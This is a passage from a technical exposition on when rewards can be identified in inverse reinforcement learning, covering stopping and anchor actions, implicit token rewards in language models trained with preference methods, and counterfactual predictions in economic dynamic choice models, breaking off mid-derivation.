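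Suppose there is one state besides "end" and the agent can continue or stop. Let T = 2, γ = λ = 1 and g = 0, with a reward of 0 for either action. At t = 1, the agent stops with probability 1/2. At t = 0, continuing leads to another choice with soft value log 2, so the agent stops with probability 1/3. The table shows how adding a constant to both rewards affects these probabilities.

| Constant added | Probability of stopping at t = 0 | Probability of stopping at t = 1 |
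|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.576 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.5 |

The analyst can recover the rewards from these probabilities. If x is the reward for continuing and y is the reward for stopping, the log-odds of continuing are x − y at t = 1 and x − y + V_1 at t = 0, so they differ by V_1 = log(e^x + e^y). For the original agent, the log-odds are 0 at t = 1 and log 2 at t = 0, so x = y and V_1 = log 2. Since V_1 = x + log 2 when x = y, both rewards must be 0.

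This calculation assumes that the reward is stationary. If the reward could change over time, a higher reward for continuing at t = 0 could explain the same choices. In environments where a stationary reward with known g was identified up to a constant, a known payoff after ending can also determine that constant.

### If ending is not worth zero

Software often treats the reward as zero after an episode ends because doing so is convenient. Gleave and Toyer warn that implementations of inverse reinforcement learning often make this assumption implicitly, and that some neural network designs force the learned reward to be always positive or always negative until the episode ends. An always-positive reward encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and an always-negative one encourages it to finish quickly, regardless of what the demonstrator wanted.

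This bias can even make a method look successful. Gleave and Toyer cite the finding that a simulated hopping robot appears competent if it receives only a fixed positive reward until it falls. They recommend comparing algorithms on fixed-length episodes, where this bias does not arise.

The alternative is to learn the value of the absorbing state. *LS-IQ* (2023), an infinite-horizon method, uses r_A/(1−γ) for this value, where r_A is the reward per step after the episode ends. With r_A = −1 and γ = 0.99, the value is −100. If the process also stops at a fixed time T, the value depends on the time left, and with ten steps remaining it is only about −9.6.

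The same question comes up when a reward is learned from people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) sets the reward after termination to zero and includes stretches that end early, so that adding a constant to all rewards has a detectable effect. The paper acknowledges that zero may be wrong if finishing one task frees the agent to earn rewards elsewhere.

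Suppose the agent's later opportunities are worth w whenever the episode ends, including at time T, but the analyst assumes they are worth nothing. The two accounts differ by a potential of −w in every state, so the analyst infers running rewards that are too low by (1−γ)w. With γ = 0.99 and w = 100, the inferred reward for each decision is 1 too low, and the analyst mistakes the agent's eagerness to start the next task for dislike of the present one.

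### A stopping action with a known payoff

Suppose that in every state the agent has an action, stop, that pays a known amount k and ends the episode. Nothing follows it, so Q_t(s,stop) = k. The soft-optimal rule says that Q_t(s,a) = V_t(s) + λ log π_t(a|s) for every action, which gives

V_t(s) = k − λ log π_t(stop|s).

The probability of stopping thus determines the soft value of each state at each time. With k = 0 and λ = 1, a state where the agent stops with probability 0.2 has a soft value of −log 0.2 ≈ 1.609, and a state where it stops with probability 0.01 has a soft value of −log 0.01 ≈ 4.605.

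Once the analyst knows the soft values, the inversion formula gives every other reward. Before the last decision, the analyst needs only the transitions and the stopping probabilities at times t and t+1. Suppose the agent above stops with probability 0.2 and otherwise continues to a state where it stops with probability 0.5. Without discounting, the reward for continuing is log(0.8/0.2) − 0.693 ≈ 0.693.

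At the last decision, continuing leads to a state with terminal reward g(s′), which can't be inferred from later choices because there are none. The same probabilities then give a reward of 1.386 − g(s′). Only this step uses the terminal reward, so an error in it does not affect the rewards inferred for earlier steps.

This result does not require a stationary reward. With 10 states, 20 decisions and a reward that may change at every step, 210 numbers were free when g was unknown. Knowing the stopping payoff fixes 200 of them, leaving only the 10 values of g free. If the agent can stop only in some states, its choices reveal the soft values only in those states.

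The precision of the estimates depends on how often the agent stops. With 500 observations of a state at a given time, the standard error of the soft value is about 0.09 if the stopping probability is 0.2 and 0.44 if it is 0.01. But frequent stopping leaves few episodes to observe at later times. If the agent stops with probability 0.2 at each decision, only about 144 of 10,000 episodes reach the twentieth decision.

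### Anchor actions

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) assumes an anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows in every state and which does not have to end the episode. The paper's usual example is doing nothing, such as a firm not entering a market, which typically gives zero reward. The rewards for all other actions may depend on both state and action, and transitions may be random.

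If the anchor action in state s is a_s, the inversion formula rearranges to

V_t(s) = r_t(s,a_s) − λ log π_t(a_s|s) + γ(P_t V_{t+1})(s,a_s).

The analyst starts from V_T = g and works backwards. The calculation is the same as for an agent that must take the anchor action at every step and receives that action's known reward plus −λ log π_t(a_s|s) each time. Geng and colleagues use the infinite-horizon version of this equation.

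In the two-state example, suppose the analyst knows that staying pays 0 in L and 1 in R at both decisions. At t = 1, the soft values are 0.693 and 1.693. At t = 0, staying in L has probability 0.269, so V_0(L) = 0 + 1.313 + 0.693 = 2.006, which is the true value. The same calculation gives V_0(R) = 3.006, and the analyst can then recover the original reward without assuming it is stationary.

An ordinary anchor, unlike a stopping action, leaves each value dependent on later ones, so an error in g affects all earlier values, although discounting reduces it. If g is wrong by 1 in every state and γ = 0.9, the soft value ten steps earlier is wrong by about 0.35.

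*Deep PQR* estimates the policy first, then the Q-values of the anchor action, and finally the rewards. This becomes unreliable when the agent rarely takes the anchor action, and there may be no natural anchor at all. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the method by fixing an average reward in each state instead. The analyst chooses weights μ(a|s) that add up to 1 and requires

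Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = b(s)

for some chosen function b. An anchor action is the case where all the weight is on one action. Equal weights with b = 0 make the rewards in each state add up to zero. In the paper's experiments, the general method was more stable than *Deep PQR* when anchor actions were rare or there were many actions.

The derivation carries over to finite horizons. Averaging the inversion formula with these weights gives

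V_t(s) = b_t(s) + Σ_a μ(a|s) [ −λ log π_t(a|s) + γ(P_t V_{t+1})(s,a) ],

which again determines all soft values backwards from g.

If a separate dataset records the average outcome in each state under the agent's own policy, the analyst can set μ = π and use those averages as the function b. In medicine, historical outcomes under standard care could provide these averages. The outcomes must represent what the agent values, in units that match the temperature.

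### Mortgage default and the discount factor

Economists have used a stopping action to study decisions they could observe for only part of the horizon. In *A Dynamic Model of Subprime Mortgage Default* (2013), Bajari, Chu and colleagues followed about 12,000 borrowers with 30-year mortgages. Each month, a borrower could default, pay off the loan early or make the regular payment. Default ends the problem in their model. Their data covered at most the first ten years of each loan, so they could not solve the problem backwards from its last month. Instead, they used the probability of default in the following month to measure the value of still having the mortgage.

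They also showed that such data can identify the discount factor. In the two-state example, γ = 1 with a reward of 1 in R and γ = 0.5 with a reward of 2 in R led to the same policy, because choices revealed only the discounted later values. When the agent can stop, the stopping probability at t+1 reveals V_{t+1}, up to the stopping payoff, and the choice at time t reveals how much the agent responds to that value.

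We can see this by extending the continue-or-stop example to three decisions, with γ = 0.9 and both rewards still zero.

| Time | Probability of stopping | Log-odds of continuing | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 0.948 | 1.275 |
| 1 | 0.349 | 0.624 | 1.053 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.693 |

The log-odds of continuing are 0.324 higher at t = 0 than at t = 1. The reward for continuing is the same at both times, so the whole difference comes from the next soft value, which is 0.360 higher (1.053 instead of 0.693). The discount factor is therefore 0.324/0.360 = 0.9. The analyst doesn't need to know g, or even the stopping payoff if it is stationary, because a stationary payoff cancels when one soft value is subtracted from the other.

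Daljord, Nekipelov and Park (2019), in *A Simple and Robust Estimator for Discount Factors*, turn this ratio into an estimator that does not require a model of the payoffs. They applied it to the mortgage data and found a discount factor statistically indistinguishable from those found by estimating the discount factor and payoffs together. The estimator needs at least three consecutive periods, and the next soft value must change over time. If that change is close to zero, small sampling errors can greatly distort the ratio.

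The stopping payoff is harder to identify. Suppose an analyst sees all three stopping probabilities but does not know that t = 2 is the last decision, and wrongly assumes that the reward for stopping is 1. Every soft value then rises by 1. The inferred reward for continuing is 0.624 + 1 − 0.9 × 1.693 = 0.1 at t = 1, and also 0.1 at t = 0. These rewards fit the stopping probabilities perfectly, but the reward for continuing seems to be 0.9 lower than the reward for stopping, although the true rewards are equal.

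The analyst can detect this error from the last decision if they know that it is the last and that g = 0. The agent is indifferent at t = 2, so continuing must give the same reward as stopping, which contradicts the values 0.1 and 1. Only a stopping payoff of 0 gives the same reward for continuing at all three decisions.

Bajari and colleagues prove a general version of this result in their published article, *Identification and semiparametric estimation of a finite horizon dynamic discrete choice model* (2016). If payoffs in the final period are the same as in earlier periods and the analyst observes choices in the final period, the payoffs of all actions are identified without assuming a payoff for any of them. The mortgage data did not meet these conditions, because no loan was close to maturity and the last payment has a different payoff, since it also brings full ownership of the house.

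The result also depends on the transitions. If continuing always leads to a uniformly random state, the agent's choices do not reveal state bonuses that average to zero over the states.

In *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023) study agents who put extra weight on the present. They use a terminating action and stationary payoffs, again without fixing the payoff of a reference action. With an infinite horizon, the time left does not vary, so the analyst needs another source of information about γ. Shimotsu (2025) shows that shape assumptions, such as increasing or concave payoffs, can provide it.

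### Known payoffs and normalisations

The equations for an anchor action are the same whether the analyst knows its payoff or has set it to zero. Knowing the payoff rules out rewards that might otherwise have been the agent's true reward, whereas setting it to zero is a normalisation that picks one member of the equivalence class by convention.

In the two-state example, equal weights with b(L) = 0 and b(R) = 1 recover the original reward, because those are its true averages. Setting both averages to zero instead selects the reward from earlier that gives 0.5 for heading to R at the first decision and −0.5 for heading to L. This reward fits the policy equally well.

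Authors differ on how much this matters, partly because they have different aims. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which behaviour the model can represent. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) accepts an arbitrary anchor payoff if the goal is to find any reward compatible with the policy. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong payoff leads to wrong rewards, and possibly wrong predictions, even when the fit is perfect. These positions are compatible, but an analyst who wants to interpret the inferred reward needs a reason to believe the anchor payoff.

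Sometimes the rules of an activity provide that reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that assigns the server 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward known, the researchers could use the servers' choices to infer the servers' beliefs about how each type of serve affects their chance of winning.

Researchers often know only some of a firm's payoffs in advance. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, discusses a model of market entry and exit in which three quantities cannot be separated: the fixed cost of operating, the cost of entering and the scrap value a firm receives when it leaves. Researchers usually set one of them to zero. With an infinite horizon, for example, a potential that equals φ when the firm is in the market and zero when it is out raises the scrap value by φ and the entry cost by γφ, and lowers the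 fixed cost by (1−γ)φ, without changing the firm's behaviour.

Suppose γ = 0.95, and an analyst assumes the scrap value is zero and estimates a fixed cost of 1 and an entry cost of 20. A scrap value of 20, a fixed cost of zero and an entry cost of 39 would fit the data equally well. If the analyst knows only that none of the three is negative, the scrap value must be between 0 and 20 and the entry cost between 20 and 39.

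## Rewards paid only at the end, with language models as the main case

If an agent receives no reward until the episode ends, the analyst knows that every earlier running reward is zero. This is another case of payoffs known in advance. It is common among language models, because developers often train them with a single score for each complete response.

### Text generation as an episode

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because each one appends the chosen token to the text. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker, which leads to an absorbing state. Rewards are not discounted.

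Developers usually replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for diverging from a reference model π_ref, typically the same model before this stage of training. The penalty keeps responses varied and close to those for which the developers can measure reward accurately. In each state it equals

λ Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

Subtracting this penalty is the same as adding the usual entropy bonus and an extra reward of λ log π_ref(a|s) for each token. The earlier results therefore hold with r + λ log π_ref in place of r. The extra term cancels when we compare two rewards, so the equivalence theorem does not change. The inversion formula becomes

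r(s,a) = λ log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s) − V(s′),

where s′ is the text after the model adds token a. The first term on the right is the token's implicit reward. It plays the part of the myopic reward for an agent with a reference model.

The formula needs no time index because each prefix can occur at only one time. A response prefix of seven tokens, for example, can only occur at t = 7. Any time-dependent reward is therefore a function of state and action alone, so assuming a stationary reward excludes no rewards. The ambiguity is one free number per prefix, which comes to about 2.5 billion numbers for each prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of three tokens.

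In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues prove that each reward corresponds to exactly one set of soft Q-values. They note that their proof fails in environments where the agent can return to an earlier state. The backward recursion avoids this problem by giving each time step its own Q-values.

### The prompt constant

Let R(x,y) be the total reward for response y to prompt x. When we add up the inversion formula over the tokens of the response, the soft values telescope as before, which leaves

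R(x,y) = V_0(x) + λ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The last term is the sum of the tokens' implicit rewards. The other term, V_0(x), is the soft value of the prompt, and it is the same for every response:

V_0(x) = λ log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/λ).

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) notes that the sum is an average over the reference model's responses, so anyone who knows R can estimate V_0(x) by sampling. An analyst who has only the two models doesn't know R and so can't make this estimate.

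Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this equation. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. They then train the language model to score well on that reward model. The usual assumption about the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y to y′ with probability

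1 / (1 + exp(−[R(x,y) − R(x,y′)])).

Both totals contain V_0(x), so it cancels. The developer can therefore adjust the language model directly until its implicit rewards predict the choices, without a separate reward model.

Even unlimited comparisons between responses to the same prompt would not reveal the prompt constant. If two responses are worth 1 and 0, people choose the first 73% of the time, just as they would if the responses were worth 101 and 100. Adding any function of the prompt to R also leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, so the model's behaviour doesn't reveal the constant either. Direct preference optimisation selects the reward for which V_0(x) = 0. An answer with an implicit reward of 2 therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer to a different question with an implicit reward of 1. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would reveal the difference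 between their constants, but the method assumes that both responses answer the same prompt.

### A two-token example

Suppose the prompt asks for 6 × 7 and the model can write only the tokens 4 and 2. Every response has two tokens, the reference model chooses each token with probability 1/2, and λ = 1. The response 42 receives a reward of 1 at its last token, and the other three responses receive 0.

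Working backwards gives the prefix 4 a soft value of log((e + 1)/2) ≈ 0.620 and the prefix 2 a soft value of 0. The prompt constant is log((e^0.620 + 1)/2) ≈ 0.357. The table shows the policy and three rewards that fit it.

| Prefix | Next token | Probability | End-only reward | Implicit reward | Reward for the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0.650 | 0 | 0.263 | 1 |
| none | 2 | 0.350 | 0 | −0.357 | 0 |
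| 4 | 2 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.380 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.269 | 0 | −0.620 | −1 |
| 2 | either | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under all three rewards, the response 42 has a total reward exactly 1 higher than any other response. The implicit reward totals are lower than the end-only totals by the prompt constant, 0.357. The last column comes from a potential of −1 at the prefix 4, which adds a reward for a correct first digit and cancels it if the second digit is wrong. We cannot tell from the policy which of these descriptions is right.

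An analyst who knows that reward arrives only with the last token can choose between them. The potential then cannot change the reward for any earlier token, so φ(s) = φ(s′) at every step before the last. All prefixes therefore have the same potential, and the only remaining change adds the same number to the reward of every complete response. In the example, this reduces the three free numbers (one each for the empty prefix, 4 and 2) to one, the prompt constant.

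In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward comes only at the end because the reward model scores only the finished response. Someone studying human writers, or a model that was graded on individual steps, would need another reason to make that assumption. Developers may also deliberately spread the reward across the response. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a model's predictions about response length as a potential, which gives feedback at every token without changing the objective.

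### What an implicit reward measures

When the reward is paid only at the end, the inversion formula gives every token before the last an implicit reward of V(s′) − V(s), the change in the soft value of the text when that token is added. In the example, writing 4 first raises the soft value from 0.357 to 0.620.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use this to grade the steps of solutions to maths problems. They train a model so that the total implicit reward of a complete solution predicts whether it is correct, and then score each step by its own implicit reward. They prove that the implicit rewards up to any step add up to

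λ log E[ exp(R/λ) ],

where R is the total implicit reward of the complete response and the expectation is over the reference model's continuations. This quantity lies between the average and the best value of R among the continuations.

At low temperatures, the soft value is close to the highest reward still reachable. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 0.05, which makes the soft value in the two-token example 0.931 at the start and 0.965 after writing 4. Writing 4 doubles the reference model's chance of a correct answer from 25% to 50%, but its implicit reward is only 0.035. Writing 2 instead has an implicit reward of −0.931. So these scores mostly penalise mistakes that rule out a correct answer, and they don't measure changes in the probability of success.

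The identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, because R is defined as their log-ratio. It therefore provides no evidence that the scores track correctness. Whether they do depends on how well the totals fit the correctness labels.

### Reading token rewards out of trained models

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, show that training a model to imitate written demonstrations is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They conclude that the trained model contains a reward for every token, but state that this reward is unique only up to shaping. Their result therefore supports comparing complete responses to the same prompt, but does not establish how much reward any particular token received.

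They score each token by its log-probability under the final model minus its log-probability under a half-trained copy. Without the subtraction, the scores would favour short responses, because log-probabilities are never positive. With it, the final model is soft-optimal for the new reward if the agent is penalised for diverging from the half-trained copy, but generally not if the agent receives the plain entropy bonus used in their derivation.

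In one demonstration, Li and colleagues changed a factor of 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct calculation of overtime pay. The altered digit received a low score, while the scores of most other tokens hardly changed. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues obtained a similar result by inserting a false salary into a summary. Under an end-only reward, a low score means that the token reduced the soft value of the text, as an error should, not that the model was penalised at that token. Both demonstrations are qualitative, so they do not show how often the scores find errors.

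*LC-ERD* (2026) makes a stronger claim about logits, the numbers that a model converts into token probabilities. It treats them as soft Q-values from which one can "directly recover the endogenous reward". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a similar claim about every model trained to predict the next token. Both claims fail because of the potential ambiguity. Adding the same number to all logits after a prefix changes the recovered rewards but not the probabilities or the training loss. In the two-token example, adding 1 to both logits after 4 lowers the recovered reward for writing 4 by 1 and raises the reward for each possible next token by 1. Differences in total reward between responses to the same prompt do not change.

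A reward in the equivalence class can also be a poor training signal if the objective changes. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a "triviality bias" when log π is the reward for each token. The theory predicts this, because log π reproduces the policy only together with the entropy bonus, and an agent that maximises log π alone writes the most predictable text it can.

Estimating implicit rewards is a separate problem. An analyst who knew the total reward for every possible response could work out the implicit reward of each token, because the probabilities of complete responses determine those of their tokens. But real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that many ways of dividing the total among tokens then fit the labels equally well. They instead train the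 average implicit reward of every prefix to predict whether the finished answer is correct.

The table gives the methods' average scores on two tasks: choosing the best of several answers and finding wrong steps in a solution. The scores are for two sizes of the Qwen3 language model, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Training data for the implicit rewards | Best answer, 0.6B | Wrong steps, 0.6B | Best answer, 8B | Wrong steps, 8B |
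|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of complete responses | 26.3 | 27.8 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Correctness of complete responses | 25.1 | 25.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Correctness, applied to every prefix | 28.1 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 45.6 |

Training on every prefix helps much more with finding wrong steps than with choosing answers, as one would expect if the totals were accurate but divided wrongly among tokens. However, the solutions in the second task had a different format from the training data, which may explain part of the gap. *Se-DPO* (2026) gives further evidence that token scores are unstable. The 20% of tokens with the largest implicit rewards during training with direct preference optimisation overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end.

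### Whether trained models are soft-optimal

A model's implicit rewards always fit its own policy. But they add up to the training reward, apart from the prompt constant, only if training finds the exact optimum for the stated λ. There are several reasons to doubt that it does.

Direct preference optimisation can miss the optimum because a real model cannot represent every policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that the method then finds the closest reward the model can represent, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. The resulting model can reverse people's preferences, or even have a lower average reward than before training.

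Reinforcement learning often applies a different penalty from the intended one. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that a number of open-source projects compute the gradient of the divergence penalty incorrectly. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies a mismatch between the intended and applied penalties in GRPO, an algorithm for training models to reason, when the responses come from an earlier version of the model. In experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), two settings with biased gradients made training unstable or made it collapse. An analyst who uses the developer's stated λ for a model trained with a mismatched penalty may therefore infer the wrong reward.

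A developer who knows R can measure how far a model is from the optimum. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves that λ times the divergence between the trained and optimal policies equals the amount by which the trained model's expected reward minus penalty falls short of V_0(x), the best attainable value. In the two-token example, V_0(x) is 0.357. The reference model has an expected reward of 0.25 and no penalty, so its shortfall is 0.107. At low temperatures, rare correct responses dominate V_0(x), and estimating it for a hard question can take many samples.

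Tests on reworded responses provide indirect evidence. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two kinds of reward model on the same comparisons, one using implicit rewards and the other with a separate output for the score. The implicit model was less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, although it did as well or better on maths and code. If people value two wordings equally, a model that is soft-optimal for their preferences must give both the same total implicit reward. Razin and colleagues show that training can raise the total for one wording while leaving the total for the other unchanged or lowering it.

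A model's implicit rewards can rank responses accurately even when the model cannot produce good ones. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit rewards ranked the correct route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, but the models never generated a correct route. This can happen because training can greatly increase a response's probability relative to the reference model and still leave it close to zero.

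### End-only rewards with random transitions

Transitions become random when a user replies or a search engine returns results between the model's tokens. The total reward is then

R = V_0(s_0) + λ Σ_t log( π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + Σ_t [ V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − (P_t V_{t+1})(s_t,a_t) ].

The brackets, which measure luck in the transitions, do not cancel when we compare two conversations. Suppose the model writes the same tokens in both, but one user happens to give a more useful reply and the outcome is better. The implicit rewards are then equal, so they predict that people are equally likely to prefer either conversation, but people will tend to prefer the one with the better outcome.

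In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues suggest extending direct preference optimisation to conversations and to agents that browse the web, but their derivation does not cover these cases if the users' replies or the search results are random. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes token-level rewards in conversations as noisy and prone to overfitting, and randomness in the users' replies may be one reason.

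Random transitions also leave more of an end-only reward undetermined. As with state bonuses, a change to the final reward is undetectable only if no action affects its expected value. In text generation without interruptions, only the prompt constant meets this condition. With random replies, each reply acts like a new prompt with its own constant, and the model's earlier choices constrain only the averages of these constants.

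For example, suppose a user is equally likely to be pleased or annoyed whatever the model writes first, and the model then writes a closing message. A bonus of 10 for every conversation with a pleased user would not change the model's behaviour. But if one opening message pleased the user 80% of the time and another 40%, the bonus would make the first worth 4 more than the second, and the model's choice between them would reveal the bonus.

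## Predicting behaviour under a new horizon, discount factor or environment

Analysts often infer a reward to predict what the agent will do in a new setting. Since many rewards fit the same policy, a prediction is reliable only if all of them lead to it. Two candidate rewards that differ by h lead to the same behaviour in the new setting exactly when h is a shaping term there too, meaning that some potential solves the equations of the equivalence theorem with the new horizon, discount factor and transitions.

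### Two rewards that fit the same record

In the two-state example, the original reward is 1 for each decision made in R, with no terminal reward. The alternative found earlier is 1 for choosing to go to R or stay there, with a terminal reward of −1 in R. Both fit the observed policy. The table shows the probability of choosing to switch in L at each decision after various changes. The alternative keeps its terminal reward in every row except the fifth.

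| Change | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731, 0.500 | 0.731, 0.500 |
| The episode has a third decision | 0.731, 0.731, 0.500 | 0.731, 0.731, 0.500 |
| The agent gets a bonus of 1 for making its second decision in R | 0.881, 0.500 | 0.881, 0.500 |
| The agent cannot stay in R at its second decision | 0.576, 0.500 | 0.576, 0.500 |
| The analyst drops the terminal reward | 0.731, 0.500 | 0.731, 0.731 |
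| The discount factor falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.622, 0.500 | 0.731, 0.622 |
| Switching from L always fails | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.731, 0.731 |
| The reward for switching from L doubles | 0.731, 0.500 | 0.799, 0.731 |

The fifth row shows a mistake that is easy to make, because software that stores an inferred reward may store only the running part. The alternative predicts the right behaviour at every horizon as long as its terminal reward is kept. Without the terminal reward, it predicts that the agent will still head for R at the last decision.

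When switching from L fails, both actions leave the agent in L. They are equally good under the original reward, but the alternative reward still favours choosing to switch. If it rewarded arriving in R, a failed attempt would receive no reward and the predicted probability of switching would again be 0.5. Rewarding arrival is the original form of shaping by Ng and colleagues, which leaves the predicted policy unchanged under any transitions. We cannot tell from the record whether the reward is for choosing R or for arriving there, because every such choice in it succeeded.

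### Predictions that do not require the true reward

Economists call a prediction about a hypothetical change a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which counterfactuals the data determine even when the payoffs remain ambiguous. Their model has an infinite horizon and stationary payoffs, but for finite episodes several of their results follow directly from the equivalence theorem.

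A known bonus adds the same amount to every candidate reward, so the difference h between two candidates stays the same and the response to the bonus is identified, as Arcidiacono and Miller showed for short records. The response to removing an action is also identified. The theorem has one equation for each action in each state, and removing an action only deletes equations, so the old potential still solves those that remain. Doubling all rewards, including the terminal one, doubles both h and the potential, so the equations still hold.

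Doubling the reward for one action is different, because h then doubles in some equations and not in others. This matters for percentage subsidies. In the market-entry example from the discussion of known payoffs, an entry cost of 20 with no scrap value fitted the data as well as an entry cost of 39 with a scrap value of 20. A 10% subsidy is worth 2 in the first case and 3.9 in the second. In a numerical example, Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that assuming zero fixed costs inflates the estimated entry costs and scrap values so much that, with a percentage subsidy, firms seem to profit from entering and leaving repeatedly. A subsidy of a known amount would not cause this problem.

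For changes to the transitions or the discount factor, Kalouptsidi and colleagues give an exact condition. Let P_a be the transition matrix for action a, and choose any action J as a reference. With an infinite horizon, a change h_J in the rewards for J is undetectable only if the rewards for every other action change by

h_a = A_a h_J, where A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)^{-1}.

Most changes to the transitions or discount factor alter at least one of the matrices A_a. When that happens, some reward changes that were undetectable before will affect behaviour, so the prediction depends on which reward the analyst picked.

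If an action is added, the data determine the new behaviour only in special cases, for example if the new action amounts to tossing a coin between two existing ones. Researchers also ask how one group would behave with another group's preferences. If they transfer the payoffs of only some actions, the data never determine the answer. If they transfer all payoffs, the data determine it when both groups face the same transitions, and otherwise only if the two groups' matrices A_a coincide.

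An analyst who can predict behaviour may still be unable to determine the effect on the agent's welfare, which is the new soft value minus the old one. When a known bonus is added to the reward, the potential appears in both values and cancels. When all rewards are doubled, the potential is doubled in the new value but not in the old one, so the difference depends on which compatible reward the analyst chose.

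Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied American farmland, where field owners decide each year whether to plant crops and changing the use of a field is costly. An earlier model had set some of these switching costs to zero because better information was lacking. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated them from land resale prices and rejected the assumption that they were zero. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But their predictions differ for a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertilizer tax might cause, and sometimes even the direction of the response differs.

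Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can make more predictions possible. Suppose a firm's profit is a known function of market conditions it cannot influence, minus an unknown fixed cost for each action that does not vary with those conditions. If the conditions vary enough, the analyst can predict how the firm would respond to more volatile demand, even though the added volatility changes the transitions. The fixed costs remain as ambiguous as before. When a prediction depends on the unidentified part of the payoffs, the analyst may still be able to narrow the range of outcomes. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, studies how to do this.

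### Longer and shorter episodes

If the reward may vary freely with time, a record of T decisions contains no information about the reward for decision T+1. The reward at this added step can make any state attractive or unattractive at time T, so the analyst cannot predict the earlier decisions either.

Shortening the episode can also lead to wrong predictions. If the two-state agent makes only one decision and g is still zero, the original reward predicts an even choice. The myopic reward, which fitted the two-decision policy equally well, predicts that the agent will go to R with probability 0.731.

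The analyst also has to know whether the reward's time index is measured from the start of the episode or from the end. A mouse's thirst depends on the time since it last drank, while a commuter's hurry depends on the time left before a deadline. If an episode becomes ten steps longer, the mouse's rewards stay fixed relative to the start, and the commuter's stay fixed relative to the end. If all the observed episodes have the same length, the analyst cannot tell these cases apart.

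With a stationary reward, known g and constant transitions, n decisions are enough to predict behaviour at any horizon if the analyst knows the policy in all n states, because longer episodes add no information. Fewer decisions may not be enough. In the three-state example, two decisions do not determine the bonus for being in A. This bonus matters if the agent then makes three decisions starting in A, because going to B leads back to A for the last decision and going to C does not. With λ = γ = 1, a bonus of 1 in A multiplies the odds of choosing B by 2.7.

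### Learning from a second environment

If two agents have the same reward but live in different environments, a change to the reward is undetectable only if it is a shaping term in both. Cao and colleagues call a pair of infinite-horizon environments value-distinguishing if

w(s) − γ(Pw)(s,a) = w̃(s) − γ̃(P̃w̃)(s,a) for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. Here γ and P belong to the first environment and γ̃ and P̃ to the second. They prove that the two policies then identify the reward up to a constant, if any reward fits both. The reward may depend on the action.

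Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix. The equations form a matrix with nm rows and 2n columns, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions, and the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n−1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held for a 100-cell grid in which the agent's moves were random 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other.

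Two agents with different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough. The condition on the transitions is then the same as for identifying a state-only reward from a single agent.

The finite-horizon version is simpler because both agents reach a last step. Suppose they have the same running rewards, which may vary with time, the same terminal reward and the same temperature. An undetectable change now requires potentials φ and φ̃ with

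φ_t − γP_t φ_{t+1} = φ̃_t − γ̃P̃_t φ̃_{t+1} for t = 0, ..., T−1, and φ_T = φ̃_T = g′ − g.

Suppose the two potentials at time t+1 differ by at most a constant. Write f for φ_{t+1}. The equation at time t then requires

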